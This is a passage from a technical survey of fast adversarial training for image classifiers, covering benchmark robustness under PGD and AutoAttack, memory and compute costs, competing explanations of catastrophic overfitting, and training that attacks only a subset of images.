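On CIFAR-10, seven fast methods scored higher than averaged PGD training under PGD-50, but none did under AutoAttack. LIET had the highest PGD-50 score, 55.97%, compared with 54.17% for averaged PGD training. Under AutoAttack, LIET's score fell by 6.0 points and averaged PGD training's by 3.7.

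SSAT lost far more, about 13 points. Its accuracy under PGD-50 was higher than GradAlign's under AutoAttack, but under AutoAttack it was about ten points worse than GradAlign. Its clean accuracy of 84.80% was among the highest in the benchmark, so a comparison based only on clean accuracy and PGD would make it look attractive.

Running PGD for more steps barely strengthens the attack, so it is no substitute for AutoAttack. Going from 10 to 50 steps lowered LIET's score by only 0.7 points and SSAT's by 0.9.

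Pan and Yao also tested the networks with the CR (constraint relaxation) attack. Its results were usually within a few tenths of a point of AutoAttack's, but it was less reliable on some failed networks. For ELLE on CIFAR-10 it gave 39.77%, more than seven points above AutoAttack, and for NuAT on CIFAR-100 it gave 17.66% instead of 14.41%. Similar results on healthy networks therefore don't guarantee that either attack can replace the other.

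### Memory and running time

Some methods save computation by using much more memory. On CIFAR-10, most single-step methods and averaged PGD training used about 1.4 GB of GPU memory. FGSM-PGI, which stores perturbations between epochs, used 2.54 GB.

The cost grows with the number and size of the images. On Tiny-ImageNet, peak memory in gigabytes was:

| Training | Memory (GB) |
| --- | --- |
| N-FGSM | 4.56 |
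| PGD, averaged weights | 4.56 |
| LIET | 4.61 |
| NuAT | 6.58 |
| GradAlign | 6.76 |
| ELLE | 8.85 |
| FGSM-PGI | 18.57 |

LIET was slightly more robust than FGSM-PGI on Tiny-ImageNet and used about a quarter of the memory. It computes one pattern per class from a plain grey image and adds or subtracts that pattern before the attack, instead of storing a perturbation for each image. FGSM-PGI could keep its perturbations in ordinary memory instead of on the GPU, but would then have to move them back and forth during training.

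The number of passes doesn't fully predict the running times of single-step methods either. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting* reports almost the same amount of computation for LIET and N-FGSM, but LIET took 101 minutes on CIFAR-10 and N-FGSM took 74. The paper attributes such differences to weight updates and to the intermediate results that some methods must keep in memory.

### Larger budgets and wider networks

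The benchmark tests one perturbation budget and small networks, where single-step training is relatively easy. The 2025 LIET paper also trained on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. At that budget, eight of its 11 fast methods scored below 5% under AutoAttack, including NuAT (0.13%) and FGSM-PGI (0.11%), both of which had come close to PGD training at 8/255. LIET reached 25.22%, about the same as averaged PGD training (25.09%), and N-FGSM reached 22.50%.

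Some methods failed with a wide 28-layer network even at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, FGSM-PGI fell from 26.76% with the 18-layer network to 1.54% with the wide one, and GradAlign fell from 26.18% to 10.00%. LIET and N-FGSM both scored slightly above 27%. These are single runs, so the failures might not occur with every seed, and the comparison doesn't include a PGD run on the wide network.

Other wide networks have given better results. *Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) used a wide 34-layer network and ConvergeSmooth, a method designed to keep training progress smooth. It reports no collapse, and robustness comparable to that of PGD training in less time. In the benchmark, FGSM-RS with ConvergeSmooth was the fastest method on CIFAR-10, scoring 48.64% in 1,824 seconds.

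### Short attacks on a billion images

The best evidence that short attacks work at scale comes from ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits training into a long phase that uses little compute per epoch and a short phase that uses more. In the standard recipe, the network first trains for 200 epochs on 112 × 112 pixel images with a one-step attack, then for 20 epochs at 224 × 224 with a three-step attack. The perturbation budget is 4/255.

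They varied the number of steps in each phase separately, using a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches. Accuracies are in percent.

| Steps, first phase | Steps, second phase | Clean | PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1 | 52.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 75.0 | 50.6 |

Longer attacks in the first phase gave no extra robustness and slightly lowered clean accuracy. In the second phase, going from one step to two added 1.7 points of robustness, and a third step added only 0.2. In earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, a weak attack was also enough for most of a run if a stronger one followed.

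If a pass on a quarter-size image counts as a quarter of a full-size pass, the first phase takes as much computation as 100 passes over the full-size dataset (200 × 2 × ¼), and the second takes 80 (20 × 4). Using three steps in the first phase would raise the total from 180 to 280, so the short attack reduces computation by an estimated 36%. Smaller images reduce computation more than the short attack does, but they also lower accuracy somewhat. A network trained at full size throughout scored 54.5% under PGD-20, two points higher.

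Wang and colleagues then trained a network with one billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous record, with 83.9% clean accuracy. They report two attack steps for the first phase of training and three for the later phase, so the record did not come from single-step training. But more than 99% of the images the network processed were in the two-step phase, at only 84 × 84 pixels.

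These results don't show that one step would be enough at larger perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that even plain FGSM training did not collapse on ImageNet at 4/255, so a short attack was fairly safe in this setting. Much of the gain over the previous record probably came from the larger network and dataset.

The largest training runs at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 still use a long attack. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps throughout their scaling study and saved computation by choosing better sizes for the network and the dataset. They matched the previous record with 20% less training computation. When they used as much computation as the previous record had, a network less than a third the size of the earlier one scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a point higher. The earlier network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on.

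A shorter attack could save considerably more compute. Each of their updates takes as much compute as 27 forward passes, and the ten attack steps account for 20 of these. Three steps would reduce the total to 13, and one step to 9, a third of the original. Their experiments do not show how much robustness a network of that size would lose from a shorter attack.

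## 2022–2026: competing explanations of the collapse

By 2021, researchers knew that a collapsed network's loss is far from linear around each image, so a single step misses adversarial examples that attacks with more steps find. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) mapped a network's decisions along the FGSM direction and found that the collapse creates a new decision boundary there. Short steps then fool the network more often than full-length ones. Teymourian and colleagues plotted the loss for CIFAR-10 and two medical image datasets. In all three, the collapse produced a bump in the loss close to the image, and the loss flattened out further along the FGSM direction.

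This describes the damage but not why training causes it. According to most explanations since 2022, the network learns a shortcut for classifying FGSM images correctly without becoming robust. The explanations differ on what the shortcut is and where in the network it forms, and the most recent one casts doubt on whether training rewards the collapse at all.

### Planting a shortcut in the data

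Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tested whether the data can cause a collapse. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image:

x̃ = x + β · v(y)

The pattern v(y) is a coarse arrangement of +1s and −1s, the same for every image with the label y. The strength β is how much the pattern changes each pixel value. An 18-layer network was then trained with FGSM on the altered images. Without the patterns, this training is stable at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255.

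When β was much smaller than the budget ε, the patterns made little difference. When β was much larger, the network could rely on the patterns alone and was highly robust. When β and ε were about equal, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero. The same thing happened on four other datasets and with a wide network.

If β is 8/255 and ε is 6/255, an attacker can weaken the pattern from 8/255 to 2/255 but can't reverse it. The weakened pattern may be fainter than the image's own content in the same directions, such as a bright sky that resembles another class's pattern. To be robust, the network has to combine the pattern with the image's ordinary features.

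To find out which features the networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on images with the correct patterns, with no patterns, and with patterns from the wrong classes. The network trained with ordinary training used only the patterns, while the one trained with PGD used both the patterns and the image content. The network trained with FGSM also used both until about epoch 8, when its robustness collapsed and its accuracy on unaltered images fell. After that, it relied on the patterns alone.

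Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also measured how sharply the loss curved around 100 training images. Curvature rose steeply at first with both PGD and FGSM. With PGD it then levelled off, but with FGSM it jumped around epoch 8 and ended about 100 times higher. They argue that combining the two kinds of feature makes the network less linear, which eventually stops FGSM from working. Once the attack is harmless, the easy features are enough to keep the training loss low.

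A further experiment supports the first part of this argument. Before adding the patterns, the researchers removed all image content that lay in the same directions, so the network no longer had to combine overlapping features. Curvature stayed low, and training didn't collapse at any of the settings they had used before.

It is harder to show that natural photographs cause collapses in the same way, because nobody can list their robust and non-robust features. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 images did prevent the collapse at 8/255, raising the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%, but at 16/255 robust accuracy remained at 0.0%. The explanation also depends on curvature making FGSM ineffective, but the small network of Sivashankar and Selvam kept gaining robustness after losing much of its local linearity.

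*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) also attributes the collapse to shortcuts, but to ones in the adversarial examples rather than the original images. A neural tangent kernel describes how a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. By this measure, FGSM-trained networks differed greatly from PGD-trained ones and resembled ordinary, non-robust networks.

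### Reading the label from the perturbation

An FGSM perturbation depends on the image, the network's weights and the label. He, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that a collapsed network recognizes the label from the perturbation. They call this self-fitting because the network learns a signal that its own gradient produces. The idea resembles label leaking, described in 2016, but they tested it more directly.

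In one experiment, researchers gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation as if that label were correct, and counted how often the network predicted it. A normal network would predict the random label for fewer than 10% of images, since FGSM pushes the prediction away from the label it is given. Collapsed networks predicted it for up to about 40% of images at a budget of 8/255 and for more than 90% at 16/255, where the perturbation almost completely determined the prediction, regardless of the image.

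He et al. then looked for the part of the network that recognizes this signal. After the collapse, a few of the 64 channels in the first layer (each the output of one filter) varied much more than the others. Removing the most variable channel cut accuracy on FGSM images from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. In a network that had not collapsed, the same removal lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points. The result is similar to Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2020 finding of one dominant filter in a tiny network, but He et al. used a full-sized one.

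When training continued without the channel, robustness returned for some epochs and then collapsed again. Damaging the shortcut therefore helps only until the network learns another.

The self-fitting explanation also suggests that a better starting point won't prevent the collapse if the final step still adds a strong signal. He et al. ran PGD-7 before each FGSM step at 16/255, and training still collapsed eventually. Multi-step training also collapsed when each step was 12/255 or larger, and adding more steps didn't help.

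The results at 8/255 are less convincing. The collapsed network classified 99.3% of FGSM images correctly, but the perturbation alone determined its prediction for at most about 40%. Random-label accuracy also kept rising after the collapse, so self-fitting could be partly a result of the collapse.

Self-fitting doesn't explain every collapse either. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the smallest change needed to alter the network's decision. This training also collapsed, but no new boundary appeared along the attack direction. Instead, the attack's perturbations became too short to be effective. In both kinds of collapse, training weakened its own attack, but in different ways.

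### Shortcuts in the early layers

In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) extended the search beyond the first layer. They trained an 18-layer network with FGSM-RS at 16/255, then randomly changed the weights of one layer at a time and measured the effect on the loss. Before the collapse, the early layers were less sensitive than the late ones. As robustness fell, the early layers became sensitive first, and by the end they were the most sensitive.

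The largest singular values of the early layers nearly tripled. A layer's largest singular value is the most it can stretch a signal, so these layers could now amplify small changes in the image much more.

Lin and colleagues then deleted weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network. Deleting small weights made almost no difference. Deleting the largest 10% lowered accuracy on FGSM images by 22 points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Deleting large weights from late layers had less effect. They concluded that large weights in the early layers form "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which protect the network only against single-step attacks.

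The large early weights clearly matter for accuracy on FGSM images, but deleting them restored very little robustness. They may not be the only damage, or deleting them may also have harmed useful features.

The proposed remedy, LAP, shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss before each update, with the largest shifts in the early layers. It reuses the gradient calculation from the attack, so it lengthens an epoch only from 11.0 to 11.8 seconds. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, LAP raised the final accuracy of FGSM-RS under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 15.69%, compared with 21.98% for PGD-10 training.

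A version that didn't favour the early layers also prevented the collapse and scored 12.53%, but its clean accuracy was only 30.00%, compared with 64.83% for LAP. Concentrating on the early layers reduces the loss of clean accuracy but isn't necessary to prevent the collapse, so LAP's success is weak evidence that the collapse starts in those layers.

### A trigger that training creates by itself

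Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor attack. In such an attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training images. The network learns to assign any image with the trigger to a class the attacker chose, but classifies other images normally.

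"Unlearnable" data, a closer parallel, is made by adding a perturbation to every training image so that a network learns the perturbations instead of the image content. Zhao and colleagues regard the collapse as a milder case of this, in which the FGSM perturbations act as weak triggers.

If they are right, perturbations for images of the same class should share a pattern. Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and added a penalty that pushed new perturbations away from that average. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the penalty prevented the collapse. Final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.00% to 14.76% for FGSM-RS and from 0.08% to 22.19% for FGSM-MEP.

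They also borrowed remedies from research on backdoors. Training a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch reversed the collapse, but it tended to return. A more lasting remedy penalizes weights that are unusually large for their layer. It kept all three FGSM-RS runs stable at 16/255, with a final accuracy of 15.70% under AutoAttack. An ordinary penalty on the size of all weights did not keep training stable.

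The same penalty partly solved the problem of unlearnable data. When the planted perturbations were no larger than 4/255, it raised accuracy on clean images from 17.50% to 86.71%. At 8/255, accuracy was only 46.57% with the penalty, compared with 86.32% with adversarial training. This supports the view that the collapse and unlearnable data share a mechanism when the planted perturbations are small.

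Direct measurements of the perturbations fit the trigger explanation less well. In a healthy network, the perturbations formed separate groups for different classes, but in a collapsed network these groups overlapped completely. Perturbations within a class were also less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, although a shared trigger should have made them more alike. Zhao and colleagues argue that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation, which is possible but makes the claim hard to check.

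The random-label test shows that perturbations can carry label information. But the signal could differ from image to image, so it is not necessarily a universal trigger.

### Growth of the mixed Hessian

*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, blames a quantity that links the image to the weights. The mixed Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to both:

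M = ∂²ℓ / ∂x ∂θ

The matrix M has one row per pixel value and one column per weight. Each entry measures how fast the loss gradient with respect to that pixel value changes as the weight changes. A small weight update Δθ therefore changes the image gradient by about M · Δθ.

For example, suppose the gradient at one pixel value is 0.02 and the matching entry of M for one weight is −5. Increasing the weight by 0.01 changes the gradient by −0.05, to −0.03. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so this update reverses the attack on that pixel value. If many entries of M are large, a single update can change much of the attack.

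The matrix also determines how the attack affects training. If the loss is nearly linear around the image, FGSM raises it by ε‖g‖₁, where g is the image gradient. The attack then adds the following to the gradient used to update the weights:

ε · Mᵀ · sign(g)

A larger M can therefore make the weight updates larger, and larger updates change the image gradient more. This feedback might explain why a collapse is so sudden.

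*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* attributes the collapse to rapid growth in the mixed Hessian. To prevent the collapse, it proposes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With this penalty, single-step training matched or surpassed the robustness of multi-step training. The penalty also made multi-step training more robust, so it seems to do more than compensate for the weak single-step attack.

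The penalty's success is indirect evidence that the mixed Hessian causes the collapse. Penalizing differences between output distributions could also reduce curvature around the image or limit the effect of the attack. To show that the mixed Hessian is responsible, an experiment would have to change it while keeping that curvature and the attack's effect about the same.

### Drifting weights

In November 2026, Pan proposed that the weights drift out of the robust region because the training loss hardly changes along the way. Pan trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, following the protocol of the April 2026 benchmark, and saved the current weights and their exponential moving average every 100 batches.

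Almost all of the collapse happened between two of these checkpoints. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout.

Pan then examined networks on a straight line between the averaged weights w̄ and the current weights w:

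w(α) = w̄ + α · (w − w̄)

Pan moved the network's weights along a straight line from the averaged weights (α = 0) to the current ones (α = 1), computing a new training attack at each point. Pan repeated this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it. The training loss never varied by more than 7.5% along a line. On the lines that ended in collapsed networks, robustness fell by 69–77%, mostly after α = 0.6, and the training loss at the collapsed end was no lower than at the start.

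Gradient descent changes weights in directions that lower the loss. If the loss is almost the same everywhere along a line, random differences between batches can push the weights along it, and gradient descent does little to move them back. Pan therefore argues that the network drifts away from a robust solution rather than finding a better one.

The loss may be less flat than the 7.5% figure suggests. The protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which, under the usual definition with ten classes, prevents the loss from falling below about 1.44. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.30. If Pan's figures include the smoothing, a 7.5% variation is 0.11 to 0.17, a noticeable part of the range from 1.44 to 2.30.

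The averaged weights also stay robust partly because the last 100 updates contribute only about 5% of the average. The average would therefore change slowly even if training were steadily pushing the weights towards collapse.

### The warning period

The collapse looks sudden only when the network is tested once per epoch. Pan's more frequent measurements showed that the cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD fell for 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, while accuracy under PGD-10 remained high.

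During the warning period, the network is still robust but its training attack is becoming less useful. This period is shorter than an epoch, so tests at the end of each epoch can easily miss it. In two runs, the variance of the cosine also rose at least 150-fold over the last 3,000 batches before the collapse.

Images lost their robustness at different times. About 16% of the initially robust validation images failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These images tended to have a smaller gap between the network's score for the correct class and its score for the next best one. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

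Accuracy against PGD-3 misleadingly rose to 86% during the collapse, which Pan attributes to gradient masking. Three short steps are too few to get past the region close to the image where the gradients mislead the attack, but ten are enough.

PGD-3 took steps of 2/255, so it could move at most 6/255 in a straight line. Teymourian and colleagues had found that a collapsed network classified FGSM images correctly at 6/255 but not at 2/255. PGD-3 may therefore have skipped over some of the errors near the image, while PGD-10 had enough steps to move back toward it. The training attack had the same weakness, so the network was in effect training on images that did not fool it, which would explain why its clean accuracy rose.

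### Resetting the weights to their average

If the averaged weights are still robust when the current ones collapse, training can continue from the average. Pan's program does the following after each epoch:

1. Measure the accuracy of the current weights under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images.
2. Compare it with the highest accuracy so far.
3. If it has dropped by more than 8 points, replace the current weights with their average.

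The program resets the weights at most five times and waits at least three epochs between resets. The benchmark protocol already includes the PGD-10 test, so the check takes no extra passes.

Pan chose a threshold of 8 points because accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best in 600 epochs of healthy training, but fell at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of every collapse. In one run, the 8-point threshold led to a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run finished at 7.94%.

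In the main experiments, Pan applied the reset to a new single-step method rather than to plain FGSM training. The method adds two penalties for differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images: the nuclear norm from NuAT and the squared difference for each image. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the most robust methods that need only two passes per update, and about two hours for PGD training.

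With the reset, this method averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 over four runs, compared with 50.10% for NuAT, the best earlier fast method on this dataset, and 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights. The method scored 27.15% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training scored 26.90%, and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, where PGD training scored 19.77%. The reset was never triggered on these last two datasets, so the gains there came from the underlying method.

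Even on CIFAR-10, there is little direct evidence that the reset helps. Two of four runs collapsed without it, scoring about 7.5%. None collapsed when it was enabled, but only one run triggered any resets. The other run that had previously collapsed finished at 50.40% without triggering a reset, so it may have avoided collapse by chance. Pan notes that merely adding measurements during training can change which runs collapse.

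Four successful runs are also weak evidence of how often the method fails. At 95% confidence, they rule out only collapse rates above about 53%, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. The reset also won't trigger if PGD-10 doesn't detect the collapse on the validation images.

Resetting the weights did not rescue plain FGSM training. The final score under AutoAttack was 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark had already obtained from averaged weights without resets. A variant that continually pulled the weights towards their average scored 0.00%. Without a limit on resets, the program reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs.

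Pan explains this failure by arguing that the weights in plain FGSM training drift steadily in one direction, so their average drifts too. But Pan had measured the flat training loss in plain FGSM runs. If the drift in those runs has a consistent direction, random differences between batches can't be its only cause.

### Which explanations are compatible?

Several of these accounts could describe parts of the same process. Combining easy and difficult features could increase curvature, and a growing mixed Hessian could make the attack unstable. A few filters in the early layers could then amplify the perturbation until the network predicts the label from it. Self-fitting and the backdoor account are especially close, since in both the perturbation helps the network classify the image.

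The explanations disagree most clearly about whether training pushes the weights towards the collapse. The shortcut accounts imply that it does, because a shortcut lowers the training loss, while Pan's account implies that it hardly does. All three of Pan's plain FGSM runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, and images failed in a similar order in separate runs, which suggests a systematic push. The planted-pattern experiments also suggest one, since removing the overlap between features prevented the collapse even though batches still varied at random.

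Both explanations could be partly right. The loss may be nearly flat while the network becomes less robust, then fall once the shortcut works well. The shortcut did eventually help in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, where accuracy on FGSM images doubled during the epoch of the collapse.

A direct test would start from a checkpoint saved a few hundred batches before a collapse and train many copies with different batch orders and batch sizes. If random drift is responsible, the copies should collapse at widely varying times and their weights should move in different directions. Larger batches, which make updates less random, should delay the collapse. If a shortcut is attracting the weights, most copies should collapse at about the same time and move in similar directions, even with large batches.

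Researchers also disagree about what the perturbations contain after a collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the perturbations no longer matched the planted patterns and called their directions meaningless, whereas He and colleagues found that perturbations contained label information. Running the random-label test on the planted-pattern networks would show whether their perturbations still contain label information in another form. Repeating the test every 25 batches would show whether this information appears before robustness falls, as it should if self-fitting starts the collapse.

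Researchers could distinguish self-fitting from the backdoor explanation by averaging the perturbations for one class and adding the result to images of other classes. The network should predict the first class if the perturbations share a universal trigger, but the average should have little effect if the signal depends on the individual image.

Lin and colleagues measured something different from Pan, which is why their papers seem to disagree about where the collapse happens. Lin and colleagues found that the early layers became the most sensitive. Pan found that the weights in late layers had changed the most in total, which is unsurprising because those layers contain most of the weights in an 18-layer network. A small change in an early layer can have a large effect on every layer after it.

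Pan also restored the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most to their state before the collapse. This raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage was probably spread across the network. But choosing weights by their total change favours the late layers. Restoring the first five layers and the last five in separate tests would be a fairer way to check whether the early layers are responsible.

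## 2021–2025: attacking only some of the training examples

Most of the methods so far shorten the attack but still attack every training image. Between 2021 and 2025, several groups instead reduced the number of images they attacked. Some dropped images from training, while others trained on every image but attacked only a fraction ρ of them. The two strategies save different amounts of computation and have different side effects.

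### What each strategy saves

If the program keeps a share s of the images and attacks all of them, the attacks and the weight updates both shrink in proportion:

relative cost = s

If it trains on every image but attacks only a fraction ρ, it saves nothing on the weight updates, and each batch takes 1 + ρK passes instead of 1 + K:

relative cost = (1 + ρK) / (1 + K)

The table applies both formulas to a share of 30%, with passes counted per batch of original images.

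| Strategy | Passes, K = 10 | Saving | Passes, K = 1 | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack every image | 11 | – | 2 | – |
| Keep 30%, drop the rest | 3.3 | 3.33-fold | 0.6 | 3.33-fold |
| Train on all, attack 30% | 4 | 2.75-fold | 1.3 | 1.54-fold |

With a one-step attack, attacking fewer images can reduce computation by at most half, because the weight update accounts for the other half. A ten-step attack on 30% of the images still takes four passes, one more than PGD-2 on all of them.

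Choosing the images can also take computation. Suppose the program runs a one-step attack on every image in each epoch to find which ones fool the network, using about 1.5 passes per batch. With ten-step training attacks and ρ = 0.3, the total rises from 4 passes to 5.5, and the saving falls to twofold. With one-step training attacks, the total is 2.8 passes, more than the 2 needed to attack every image.

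In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) put the saving at roughly 1/ρ, or fourfold for their ρ of 0.25. That is correct for the attack steps alone, but for all of training with their ten-step attack, the formula gives 11/3.5, or 3.1-fold. Their loss also uses both the clean and the attacked version of each selected image, which adds a quarter of a pass and lowers the saving to 2.9-fold.

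The measured saving was much smaller. On CIFAR-10, training time fell from 255.62 minutes to 198.53, a factor of 1.29, although the paper describes this as nearly twofold. Fixed work such as loading images would explain the gap only if it took as long as about 21 passes per batch, which is implausible. Slow selection code is a more likely cause. One of the paper's two selection rules needs a separate weight gradient for every image, but the paper doesn't specify which rule was timed.

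### Longer attacks near the decision boundary

*BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts training images into three groups by how the current network handles them. The network misclassifies outliers even without an attack. It classifies boundary images correctly unless they are attacked, and robust images correctly even under attack. An image can switch groups as the network changes.

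To find out which groups matter, they trained a small MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 0.3, leaving one group at a time unattacked and varying the number of attack steps for the other two. The baseline, attacking every image with seven steps, gave 90.6% robust accuracy. Without attacks on boundary images, robust accuracy never passed 40%. It reached at most 89.2% without attacks on robust images, and at most one point above the baseline without attacks on outliers. The experiment saved no computation because they used a ten-step attack to sort the images into groups.

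BulletTrain sorts the images without attacking them, using the variance of the network's output probabilities. The variance is high when one class gets nearly all the probability and low when the probability is spread across classes. BulletTrain makes the value negative if the prediction is wrong, and treats those images as outliers. Among the correctly classified images, those with the highest variance count as robust. The size of this group is set by a moving average of robust accuracy on recent batches, multiplied by 0.8 as a safety margin. Training with the TRADES loss already computes the outputs on clean images, so the sorting adds almost no computation.

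On CIFAR-10 with a wide 34-layer network, about 28% of images were boundary images, 54% were robust and 18% were outliers. BulletTrain usually gives boundary images ten attack steps, robust images two and outliers none, an average of 3.9 per image. An update then takes 4.9 passes instead of 11, a predicted saving of 2.25-fold. The measured saving was 2.2-fold. Accuracies in the table are in percent.

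| Attack steps with the TRADES loss | Clean | PGD-20 | Measured speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 for every image | 84.92 | 56.61 | 1.0 |
| 2 for every image | 85.43 | 50.56 | 3.0 |
| 1 for every image | 93.94 | 4.48 | 3.7 |
| 10 boundary, 2 robust, 0 outliers | 85.89 | 56.35 | 2.2 |
| 10 boundary, 0 robust, 0 outliers | 87.50 | 52.10 | 2.7 |
| 3 boundary, 2 robust, 0 outliers | 86.66 | 55.93 | 3.0 |

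Removing the two-step attack on robust images lowered robust accuracy by about four points. The network already classifies these images correctly under attack, but it seems to need occasional training on attacked versions of them to keep doing so.

The run in the last row took the same time as one that used a two-step attack on every image, but scored more than five points higher. The gap is surprisingly large, since the two runs gave images nearly the same average number of steps. Sparing the outliers may have helped, but the two-step run also used a different attack recipe, adapted from FGSM-RS, which could account for part of the difference.

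Hua and colleagues tested BulletTrain against PGD with 1,000 steps and five restarts, and accuracy was 54.41% with BulletTrain and 54.49% without it. That is reassuring, but they didn't use AutoAttack, and longer PGD attacks have missed weaknesses in other fast methods.

*Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) uses a simpler rule. It runs a basic attack on all training images to find those on which the network is easily fooled, then uses adversarial training on these and ordinary training on the rest. The paper reports faster training with comparable accuracy. With a ten-step attack, a twofold speed-up requires this subset to contain no more than 45% of the images, and a 3.5-fold speed-up no more than 21%, even if the initial scan took no time. The images that easily fool the network also change as it becomes more robust, so a subset chosen once could go out of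 date.

### Robustness on images that training never attacked

BulletTrain can attack any image at some point in training, so its results don't show whether robustness spreads from attacked images to others. *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples* (Losch, Omran and colleagues, 2024) tested this by attacking only a subset of images fixed before training. The network trained on all images, but only on unattacked versions of those outside the subset.

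They mostly used a budget that limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The usual budget of 8/255 per pixel allows a length of up to 1.74, so this is a milder test and the scores aren't comparable with those for 8/255. Training used PGD-7 and an 18-layer network, and all the robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack.

One experiment limited the attacks to a single CIFAR-10 class during training. Attacking only cats gave 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes, and attacking only cars gave 17.1%, compared with almost 0% for ordinary training. Attacking a class that is hard to recognize generally made the other classes more robust than attacking an easy one did. Similarity between classes mattered less than one might expect. Robust accuracy on trucks was 53% when only cats were attacked and 35% when only cars were.

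The unattacked classes still lost a lot compared with full adversarial training, and the losses were uneven:

| Class | Robust accuracy, all classes attacked (%) | Robust accuracy, only cats attacked (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 41 | 50 |
| Car | 85 | 61 |
| Truck | 81 | 53 |
| Bird | 53 | 28 |
| Dog | 53 | 25 |
| Deer | 60 | 16 |

Deer lost 44 points, while cats gained nine. Cars also scored higher when they were the only attacked class, at 94% compared with 85% under full adversarial training. This may be because the network learns to associate perturbed-looking images with the only class it has seen perturbed, which would raise that class's score and lower the others'.

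Robustness also spread less at larger perturbation budgets. Attacking only cats gave the other classes a robust accuracy of 58.0% at a perturbation length of 0.25, 37.8% at 0.5 and 12.0% at 1.0. Larger perturbations reduce robust accuracy under any kind of training, but the steep fall suggests that attacking only some examples is riskiest at large budgets.

Choosing individual images from all classes worked much better than choosing whole classes. The next table shows CIFAR-10 results when Losch and colleagues attacked the hardest images first. They measured difficulty by how uncertain an ordinary network was about each image throughout its training. The savings are calculated from the cost formula with K = 7 and exclude the computation needed to rank the images.

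| Images attacked | ρ | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Calculated saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 4.7-fold |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 91.2 | 59.1 | 3.3-fold |
| 15,000 | 0.3 | 90.5 | 63.3 | 2.6-fold |
| 25,000 | 0.5 | 89.4 | 66.3 | 1.8-fold |
| 40,000 | 0.8 | 89.4 | 68.7 | 1.2-fold |
| 50,000 | 1.0 | 89.2 | 69.0 | – |

Attacking the first 5,000 images provides three-quarters of the final robustness, and attacking the last 25,000 adds less than three points. Clean accuracy is slightly higher when fewer images are attacked. The pattern is similar with the usual kind of per-pixel budget.

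Ranking the images requires training an ordinary network first. If that run is as long as the main one, it adds a pass per batch and cuts the saving at ρ = 0.5 from 1.8-fold to about 1.5-fold. The ranking is probably unnecessary, because randomly chosen images gave about the same robust accuracy as the hardest ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Robust accuracy was clearly worse only when the easiest images were chosen. Losch and colleagues suspect that the variety of the attacked images matters more than their distance from the decision boundary.

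They also tested whether robustness carries over to new tasks. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 or the ImageNet subset, froze it, and trained a small new classifier on top of it for another dataset. Attacking about 30% of the original images nearly matched full adversarial training on the new task, provided that attacked images counted for more in the loss. When only ten of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes were attacked, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8% without the extra weight and 30% when the attacked and unattacked groups had equal total weight.

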